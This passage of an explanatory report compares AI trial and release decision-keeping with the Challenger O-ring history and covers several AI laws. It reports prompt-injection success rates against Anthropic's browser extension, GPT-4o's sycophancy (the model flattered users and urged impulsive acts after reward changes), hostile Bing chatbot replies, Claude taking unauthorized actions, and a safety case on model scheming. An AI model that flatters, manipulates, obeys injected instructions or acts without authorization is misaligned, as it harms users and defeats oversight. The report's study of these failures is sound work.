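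The way the safeguards work may explain the apparent contradiction. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a user asks Fable 5 about a sensitive cybersecurity topic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the same happens with some questions about biology. On June 2 Anthropic had described the hard problem as building safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers without hindering defenders. By sending a broad range of questions to a weaker model, it could settle for less precision. If so, the product Anthropic released that week partly avoided the problem rather than solving it. Alternatively, its safeguards may have improved faster than the June 2 post suggested. A dated decision record, with the test results that persuaded the approvers, would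 show which explanation is right.

Project Glasswing could provide only part of the evidence for the public release. It showed how useful the model was to defenders, and therefore how dangerous it could be to everyone else. But the partners were vetted security teams allowed to use the abilities that Fable 5 would block, so their experience could not show how well the new safeguards would work with the public, some of whom would try to get around them.

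The public documents identify the office responsible for the release. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to deploy models. NASA's records also identified the responsible offices, but the Presidential Commission still had to question people to learn what they thought they were approving.

In October Anthropic turned Project Glasswing, a restricted program, into a permanent system with three tiers of access to its most capable models. Security professionals can apply for one of the tiers, and the Glasswing partners moved into one. Anthropic announced the change at the top of the project's page and left the April announcement below it, so readers can compare the original plan with what happened.

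### A browser pilot with a number

Anthropic had run a much smaller pilot the year before, in August 2025, when it let 1,000 subscribers try Claude for Chrome, a browser extension through which the model can click buttons and fill in forms on websites. The main danger was that the model might follow instructions hidden in a malicious page. In its announcement, Anthropic reported that such attacks had succeeded 23.6 percent of the time in its tests without new safeguards and 11.2 percent of the time with them. It wanted to get these rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available.

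That November, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1 percent for its newest model in a different test. It said this was still a meaningful risk, and it opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers.

This was closer to an exit criterion than anything in the April announcement of Project Glasswing, because it included a quantity and a starting value, but it lacked a threshold and a fixed test. If Anthropic had said in August that it would wait for a rate below 2 percent on the same set of attacks, outsiders could have checked whether it had met that condition. Because Anthropic changed the test, they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better safeguards. Anthropic may have had good reason to change it, since attackers change their methods, but it could have reported results on both tests.

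### The delays of November 2026

Nine months after it gave up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed several things anyway. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely.

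Reporters who read the essay described the main delay differently. Johnson wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Anthropic had put off a model's public release and limited employees' use of it. Nolan wrote in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that it had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused the general release of new models because its tools for detecting misuse were not good enough, and separately delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. There may therefore have been three decisions, about training, internal use and release, each with its own reasons, and a separate record for each would have prevented the confusion.

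The delays support Anthropic's claim that it would still pause when it thought it necessary. In April it had added a sentence to its policy making clear that it was free to pause. Anthropic had argued for dropping the promise because a company that pauses alone falls behind, yet Nolan reports that its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of a delay's long-term effects.

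A critic could reply that Anthropic can also end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Amodei said that the company might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In the passages Johnson and Nolan report, he did not tie an extension to a particular test result. Anthropic has set firmer conditions for its staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that teams moved to security work had to meet "exit criteria" before returning to their old jobs.

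Outsiders may soon see more of the internal record. According to Johnson, Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to documents, the evaluators could read the objections that Anthropic does not have to publish. They would still be advisers, because the policy leaves the decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

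Amodei has also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also intends to publish a framework on the speed of AI development by mid-January 2027. That is about when it must decide whether to extend its delay.

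## What happened to warnings raised during AI trials?

If Anthropic's outside evaluators get to read its internal files, they may find out what became of employees' objections. More often, the public learns about objections because a company decides to describe them or a court makes people testify. Both have happened at OpenAI. In 2025, the company explained why it had released a ChatGPT update that made some of its testers uneasy. In 2026, a witness in a lawsuit described a GPT-4 trial in India, more than three years earlier, that had skipped a safety review. The questions investigators asked about the O-rings are also useful for AI trials: who noticed the problem, where they wrote it down, who saw the warning, and what managers decided.

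### An update that felt "slightly off"

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, engineers limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

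The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

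OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat and personality, using fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaved when experienced staff spent time with it | Some worried about its tone and style, and some felt it was slightly off |
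| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether it would help a malicious user, plus topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users liked the new version | They seemed to like it |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to decide whether its testers' unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

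The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, and its A/B tests used the same kind of ratings among other measures. If people reward agreement, a sycophantic model will do well in both, so the test could show that users liked the update but would probably not reveal that it was sycophantic.

Like any small pilot, the A/B test could also miss rare harms. Suppose the update would push one user in 10,000 into a dangerous decision. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 37 percent chance of including no such user, and any it did include might give the model a thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the same rate, the update would affect about 50,000 of them.

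Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position before the Challenger launch. He had a worry he could not quantify, and Marshall had tests in which the rings had sealed. But Boisjoly had named the part that might fail and explained how. OpenAI's testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy, so overruling them was easier to justify. OpenAI's decision-makers also knew about the testers' doubts, whereas Arnold Aldrich never heard Boisjoly's.

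### Was the testers' unease good evidence?

OpenAI wrote its account after it knew how the launch had turned out. It wrote "we decided" without naming anyone, and did not report how many testers had doubts. "Slightly off" is the company's summary, and the testers' original comments may have been vaguer or more alarming.

The original test instructions would also help show whether testers overlooked the sycophancy or OpenAI had directed their attention away from it. Two accounts of the testing differ on this. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that testers were instructed to focus on tone and style and were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy.

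OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. In its account, the company does not say how often testers felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease in April was weak evidence, even though it looks perceptive in hindsight. Judging their instincts only by the update that failed would repeat Marshall's mistake of comparing only the flights with damaged O-rings. OpenAI could avoid this by logging every such concern before launch and later recording what happened.

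OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. It said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. The company also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to barely notice it.

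OpenAI's promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch matters most for testers, because they no longer have to quantify a suspicion before it can count. Thiokol's engineers had no such protection. But OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behavior, how strong a concern would have to be to block a launch, or whether the approver would have to answer it in writing. Without those details, a manager could give the testers' views more weight and still overrule them as before.

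OpenAI could withdraw its update within days, whereas nobody could have called Challenger back after ignition. Being able to reverse a release makes it more reasonable to release software on incomplete evidence and monitor it, at least if the likely harms are small. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss. However, restoring the old model improves only later answers and doesn't help anyone who has already acted on bad advice. OpenAI acknowledged that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier.

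### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI's testers gave their views within the company's normal process, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before a required review.

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose models it uses in its own products. Microsoft says in a description of its AI policies that the two companies set up a review process in 2021 under a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or before it was built into another product.

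Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She said Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before this board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not consider the model itself a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to "set strong precedents" and follow its safety procedures reliably because later models would be more powerful.

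Microsoft also says that the companies used their review process for GPT-4. Both statements could be true if the board reviewed the model after the India trial but before its wider release. A record that the board reviewed GPT-4 would therefore not reveal the problem unless it included the date of the review and the date when a member of the public first used the model.

According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a Microsoft spokesperson told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The spokesperson may have had the wrong information, which a record of the model version used in each trial would have corrected.

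With both the missing review and the O-ring launch constraint, people higher up did not know that somebody had set aside a safety rule. But Marshall's database contained a reason for each of Lawrence Mulloy's waivers, while TechCrunch's report on the testimony mentions no comparable entry for the India trial. If nobody wrote one, later investigators cannot check whether Microsoft knowingly made an exception, misunderstood the rule or forgot it.

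### A complaint on a support forum

At around the same time, a user in India apparently complained about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a November 23, 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum that reported hostile replies from the chatbot. Fortune, Mollman's magazine, could not confirm that the replies were authentic.

The chatbot may not have been running on GPT-4 either. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes Microsoft as saying that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The complaint came about two years after those tests began, so the user could have been talking to an older model or to GPT-4. The complaint is therefore weak evidence that the missing review would have caught this fault.

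In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of its new Bing chatbot, which gave bizarre replies in long conversations. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* noted that similar problems had been evident the previous November.

OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Digital Trends concluded that Microsoft seemed to have ignored the warning, but Microsoft may have considered it and decided that a preview was an acceptable way to find out more.

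Microsoft said that the earlier tests in India had helped inform its work on the new Bing. That may well be true, but the statement is too general to show whether the people who approved the February preview had read the complaint. The complaint was a lasting record on a public forum, where anyone at Microsoft could have found it. As with the 1981 letters to NASA Headquarters about the first damaged O-ring, though, no one had to act on it.

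If a trial in India had already revealed the fault, Microsoft could have limited the length of conversations before the February preview began. The release still has a reasonable defense. Microsoft had opened the preview to a small but growing group, companies run previews partly to find such faults, and Microsoft limited the problem quickly. A chatbot's insults are also trivial compared with the loss of a spacecraft.

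### What OpenAI's board heard

OpenAI's directors did not learn about the India trial through any formal report. Madhyamam, summarizing a magazine investigation, says somebody told director Tasha McCauley about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. TechCrunch lists the trial among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in November 2023, though he soon returned.

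That winter, the board had received wrong information about other parts of GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

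Whether a model needed a safety review became an issue again in 2023. In a recorded deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Sam Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* adds that she still backed his return that year because she thought the company might fall apart. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

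These claims were made in a bitter lawsuit by witnesses recalling events from years earlier. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organizations whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about how a board should behave, on the assumption that Musk's lawyer would prove his facts. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company, xAI.

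A simple register listing each model or feature, whether it needed a review, and the date it passed would have removed much of the uncertainty. Murati or any director could have used it to check what Altman told them.

McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They had more power than the NASA officials who never heard about the O-ring dispute, since they could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did. But they depended on him for information. According to TechCrunch, he had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT to the public.

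### Lessons from British government pilots

OpenAI and Microsoft were two companies with one joint review board. A government may have dozens of departments and agencies running trials at once, and one can repeat another's mistake because it never heard about it.

The UK's National Audit Office, which examines public spending, surveyed 87 government bodies for a March 2024 report. It found that 37 percent had deployed AI, while 70 percent were piloting it or planning to. They were using it for tasks such as identifying objects in images, summarizing text and monitoring live data.

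A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots". A witness from the department had told the committee, "you want to run pilots, work out what works and then scale them". The committee found few examples of successful large-scale use.

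The department was already trying to share what it learned by writing guidance and case studies, setting up groups of AI practitioners, and publishing some of its own tools for others to use. It was also piloting an AI Knowledge Hub to collect good practice and lessons. Separately, a government evaluation team had published advice on measuring the effects of AI tools. The committee welcomed some of this work but recommended a systematic way to collect and share information on pilots and their evaluations.

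The committee worried mainly about duplicated effort and cost in the pilots, and it described no case of one department repeating another's dangerous trial. But the same gap in communication could keep a safety warning from reaching other departments, just as news of the O-ring launch constraint did not reach the officer running the Air Force's Titan program.

A collection of good practice may also be biased toward successes, because teams have an obvious reason to write up a successful pilot but little to gain from explaining why they quietly abandoned a tool. The National Research Council found the same bias in NASA's arguments for keeping critical parts.

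Public disclosure had also been slow. The government website where public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use held only 33 records in January 2025. The department agreed that there should be more and said that bodies had begun publishing them faster.

Better sharing would also require people who could act on a warning. In the National Audit Office's survey, 70 percent of bodies said difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to adopting AI. The committee was "seriously concerned" about whether the science department had enough influence to change what other departments did.

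The government answered the committee in 2025 with two formal responses and a letter, all listed on the inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024). In *Government AI response* (2025), TechMarketView found the government's commitments encouraging but thought its approach to digital change had altered little.

By May 2026 the science department had delayed much of the work. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarizes an update in which the department moved several deadlines from early or mid-2026 to between September and December. For example, it postponed publishing a way to measure the cost of outdated computer systems until autumn because finding the staff and resources had taken time. The summary does not include the recommendation on pilots, so the department may have finished that work or reported on it elsewhere. The committee could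 still keep asking about each delayed recommendation, because each had a number, a new date and a published reason for the delay.

By early 2026, the government appeared not to have settled how to share lessons. In February, the Treasury set up a panel of outside experts, including IBM, the London company Faculty AI and the Tony Blair Institute. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, reported that the panel would test whether lessons from pilots and early deployments were reaching other departments, and advise on expanding existing uses of AI. IBM and Faculty AI sell AI services, so they have a commercial interest in expansion. The panel would learn more about how warnings are passed on if it included pilots that departments had stopped, and asked whether anyone else considering the same tool had heard why.

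## What records does the law require of AI trials?

British departments can mostly decide whether to tell others about a failed pilot. A law can remove that choice by requiring developers to keep records for years and give them to a regulator. Most AI rules require such records for the finished product, covering how it works and how it performed in tests. Fewer require a record of the decision to let more people use it.

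### Real-world trials in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, policing and credit. The Act generally does not regulate testing before a company puts a system on the market, but its text, in the legal archive AGORA, excludes trials in real-world conditions from this exemption. Article 60 sets the rules for those trials. It has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

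Before a trial, the provider (the company developing the system) must write a testing plan. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* defines this as a document that describes the trial's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. A national regulator must approve the plan. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider can go ahead, unless national law requires explicit permission.

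The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* reproduces the other conditions. Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for some police trials, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it first tells the regulator why. The provider must report serious incidents and suspend or end the trial if it cannot immediately reduce the danger. After the trial, it must tell the regulator the final outcomes.

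A regulator would therefore hold the plan, the reason for any extension and the results. But the definition of the plan does not mention exit criteria, and Article 60 does not require the provider to explain how the results led it to sell the system. The European Commission must specify the plan's contents in more detail, so it could require a threshold for success.

Outsiders get much less information. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists what the provider must enter in an EU database: an identification number, the companies involved, a description of the system, a summary of the plan, and whether the trial was suspended or ended. The list does not include results. Readers can use a clinical trial registry to check later claims against a measure of success set in advance. They could do the same with the EU database only if the provider chose to put that measure in the summary. Entries for trials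 in policing and border control go into a non-public part of the database.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) extended Article 60 to AI in some products that have their own safety laws. For another group, including machinery, it lets each country decide whether to allow trials. A country that allows them must require a plan agreed with a regulator and most of Article 60's other conditions. The required conditions leave out registration in the EU database and the ability to reverse the system's decisions, though a country could add both.

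### Test reports for ten years, logs for six months

The Act requires a fuller file once a provider puts a high-risk system on the market.

| Record | Who can see it | How long the provider must keep it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and outcomes of a real-world trial | The national regulator | Article 60 sets no period | August 2, 2026 |
| Technical file, including test reports | National regulators | 10 years after the system goes on the market | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
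| Automatic logs of what the system did | The provider, and regulators if they ask | At least six months | The same dates as the technical file |

The technical file is the most useful of these for an investigator. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to identify the version of the system, explain the main design choices and trade-offs, and describe later changes. It must also contain test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Years later, an investigator could easily identify an engineer who signed a report of a failed test. But the file does not have to name the people who read that report and approved the release, or anyone who objected.

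It does include a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Like Thiokol's readiness certificates, the declaration records that the company vouched for its product, but not what people argued about beforehand.

The purpose of the logs, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, is "traceability of the functioning" of a system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must also identify the people who verified each result. These entries record human decisions, but only about individual cases.

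Logs must be kept for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*) and the technical file for ten years (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*). The difference would matter after an accident with a long history, such as the loss of Challenger. A ten-year file might still have held the 1977 test of the Shuttle's booster joint, but logs kept for only six months would no longer have covered flight 51-B, nine months before the accident.

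The dates create another gap. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. A provider can run a trial under Article 60 and put the system on the market before December 2027. It then has to meet the later requirements only if it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. So for some systems, a regulator may receive the trial plan but never the technical file for the product.

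Companies had a fair reason to want the delay. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that they would otherwise have had to prove compliance before the benchmarks were finished. But companies don't need a technical standard to record who approved a release.

The July amendments also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect a company's premises, ask staff to explain what inspectors find there, and order the company to keep documents. Companies that obstruct an investigation risk daily penalties. An order to keep documents cannot recover an objection that nobody wrote down. The power to question staff could be as valuable as the power to demand files, because investigators of the Challenger accident learned about the O-ring launch constraint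 through an interview.

### The EU's code for the most powerful models

Article 60 would usually not cover a preview of a general chatbot, because the developer has not designed it for a high-risk use. The EU regulates the underlying models separately, through duties that began in August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can use other methods instead. The code's safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company has obeyed the law.

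Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), each developer must write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain how it will use these levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It can develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak tests, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that people might get around.

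AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as a commitment made in advance, which leaves companies less discretion when a release is near. The developer still has some discretion, because it chooses the levels, judges the results and can revise its framework. If it revises the framework, it must record what it changed, why and when, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A regulator could then see whether a company had loosened a limit shortly before a model would have exceeded it.

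The code also requires a developer to assess, at least once a year after a release, whether it followed its own framework, and to list each departure and the reason for it. If those departures could lead to further departures, the developer must write a plan to correct them. A developer that set aside the same rule before six releases in a row would have to list all six together. Nobody did this for Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers before the accident.

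The developer must record the scaling decision in the Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office when it releases a model. It must justify accepting the risks, describe what would undermine that justification, and explain how it decided to proceed, including any part that outsiders played. The public gets a summary. Developers must keep the underlying safety records for at least ten years. The Model Report is much closer to a full decision record than the technical file for a high-risk system, although it does not have to include employees' objections.

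The code requires less each time a developer later widens access. A developer must carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and repeat it if the original justification weakens. It must also run lighter tests at points it chooses, and the code suggests "user access" as one way to define them. A company could promise new tests whenever its user base grows tenfold. It could instead schedule the tests by date and widen access between them without writing anything new.

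### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to have safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model trained with fewer could fall outside it. Most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If they redact a document for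 publication, they must keep the full version for five years.

Under SB 53, releasing a model includes giving it to outside customers, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited preview could therefore require a report. But if the company later opened the same model to millions of people, it would not need another report, because the model would be neither new nor substantially modified.

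SB 53 does more for dissent by requiring large developers to give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must update the person who raised a concern every month, and share the concerns and the company's responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter. A rule like this would have entitled Leon Ray and John Miller to regular updates on their 1979 memo about the O-rings, and the organization's leaders would have heard about it. But the rule covers substantial dangers and breaches of the law, so a tester who only felt that a model was "slightly off" might not qualify.

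The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. The amended law appears to drop the requirement for repeatable tests. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect in January 2027.

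California's law requires only summaries, which don't give enough detail to repeat a test. The EU's technical file comes closer, because it must describe the test procedures, data and measures used. But it covers high-risk systems, and outside researchers have no general right to read it.

### Pilots inside US federal agencies

The US government has separate rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a public benefit. Before putting such a system into use, an agency had to test it and write an impact assessment, with a review by someone who had not worked on the system.

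The memorandum exempted some pilots from these safeguards. To qualify, a pilot had to be limited in size and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer had to certify it and keep it on a central list. The agency was still supposed to apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption is sensible if pilots end, because it lets a team try something small without first completing all the paperwork. But a pilot could keep growing under the exemption. Recording a maximum number of users and an end date on the central list would make that easy to notice.

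The safeguards applied in full once the agency moved beyond the pilot. The memorandum therefore required the most paperwork when the agency decided to scale up, whereas the EU's Article 60 requires much of it before the trial.

A chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard for a particular system, but had to give written reasons based on that system's risks. The agency had to track its waivers centrally, confirm each year that they were still valid, report them to the budget office and publish a summary. Under such a rule, NASA would have had to recheck its 1983 waiver for the booster joint at least twice before Challenger's last flight, though a manager who still trusted the second O-ring to seal might have renewed it both times.

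### Driverless cars and public permission

Unlike a chatbot developer, a driverless car company needs California's permission for each main step in testing and deployment. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A deployment permit specifies on which roads and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the company must apply again to go beyond them. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

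The result is a dated public decision by a named authority, often with the objections attached. In August 2023 the utilities commissioners voted 3–1 to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had opposed this, saying that the cars got in the way of firefighters. Anyone can find out how each commissioner voted and what the city had warned about, which is more information than any AI developer's system card provides.

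A public process did not guarantee a good decision. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. The regulator still depended on the company for evidence, but it could suspend the permits when it no longer trusted that evidence.

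California imposed a narrower restriction on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

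Waymo had strong evidence for its general safety. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But an average over so many miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed freeway. California could treat freeways as a separate step, so it could reverse that step without shutting down the whole service.

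AI developers could object that this system would be too slow for software that changes every few weeks. Driving also has natural limits, such as roads, speeds and weather, while people use chatbots for almost anything. Regulators could still ask for a decision at a few large steps, such as extending access from selected partners to the general public, or letting a chatbot that only answered questions operate a computer.

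### Proposals in the US Congress

No US federal law requires that kind of permission for an AI model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

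Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model. That decision would be made outside the company, as it is with California's permits. How many stages of a gradual release the requirement covered would depend on what counted as a release. If a preview for 50 organizations did not count, the government would make its first decision only when the model was about to reach the public. If the preview did count, a single approval might cover it and every later stage.

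The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If the law gave them access to internal documents and meetings as well as to the models, they could see how a decision developed, including warnings left out of published reports. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. This could lead careful developers to keep proof that they took warnings seriously, but it could also lead nervous ones to discourage employees from putting warnings in writing. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

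## What would a full record from AI pilot to deployment contain?

The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside AI companies. They could sit in on meetings, but they would need records to learn about earlier decisions. Existing rules produce only partial records, because the EU's Model Report can omit employees' objections and NASA's decision memorandum can omit the alternatives officials rejected. A full record would follow one system from its first trial to general use. The failures of the Shuttle program and of recent AI trials suggest what to include.

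### Internal audits and safety cases

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written by a team mostly from Google, describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before they launch an AI product. The auditors settle what the product is for and whom it might harm, map who is building it, collect the existing documents, test the product, and reflect on the results. Each stage adds documents to a "transparency trail". One of these lists the people involved and what each contributed, so that somebody can find and question them later. The method also borrows from the record-keeping of medical device makers, which US law requires to show how they reviewed, tested and changed a design at every stage. They keep this evidence in a design history file.

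An audit like this can persuade a company to abandon a product. But Raji and colleagues illustrated theirs with two invented clients, one that wanted a smile detector and one that wanted a tool to screen for child abuse, so the paper doesn't show that audited products are safer. The audit ends with a report to managers, so a decision record also has to include what the managers did after reading it.

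Some AI developers also write safety cases, the kind of structured argument that failed to protect the Nimrod. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that a few developers use them for particular risks, and that some researchers want them to cover the overall risk of catastrophe while a model is in use. There is little guidance on how to fit the results of risk analysis into the argument, and it is unclear whether the method suits a technology that changes so quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) tries to improve AI safety cases with methods from older safety-critical industries.

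Even a good safety case can leave its role in a decision unclear. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models could not yet scheme against their developers, and cited it in the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compares these documents with the company's safety framework. It reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only a piece of research. DeepMind could have made this clear with one dated sentence naming the decision that the safety case supported.

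A full record could also test whether approvers understand what they are approving, by asking them to state the main risk in their own words. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that nobody can justify a deployment decision well without understanding the decision and how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the reasons for thinking the system safe enough. If the managers who signed the 1983 O-ring waiver had written above their signatures that the joint would usually have a backup, an engineer could have challenged the claim.

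### Before the pilot

The record starts with the question the pilot is supposed to answer, followed by the exit criteria, a stopping rule and the name of the person who will decide whether to scale up. Each exit criterion needs a numerical threshold, a fixed test and a minimum amount of evidence. Anthropic's goal for its browser extension, an attack success rate "much closer to zero", had no threshold or fixed test.

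The stopping rule sets out which event halts the pilot and who can halt it. NASA had no such rule for O-ring erosion.

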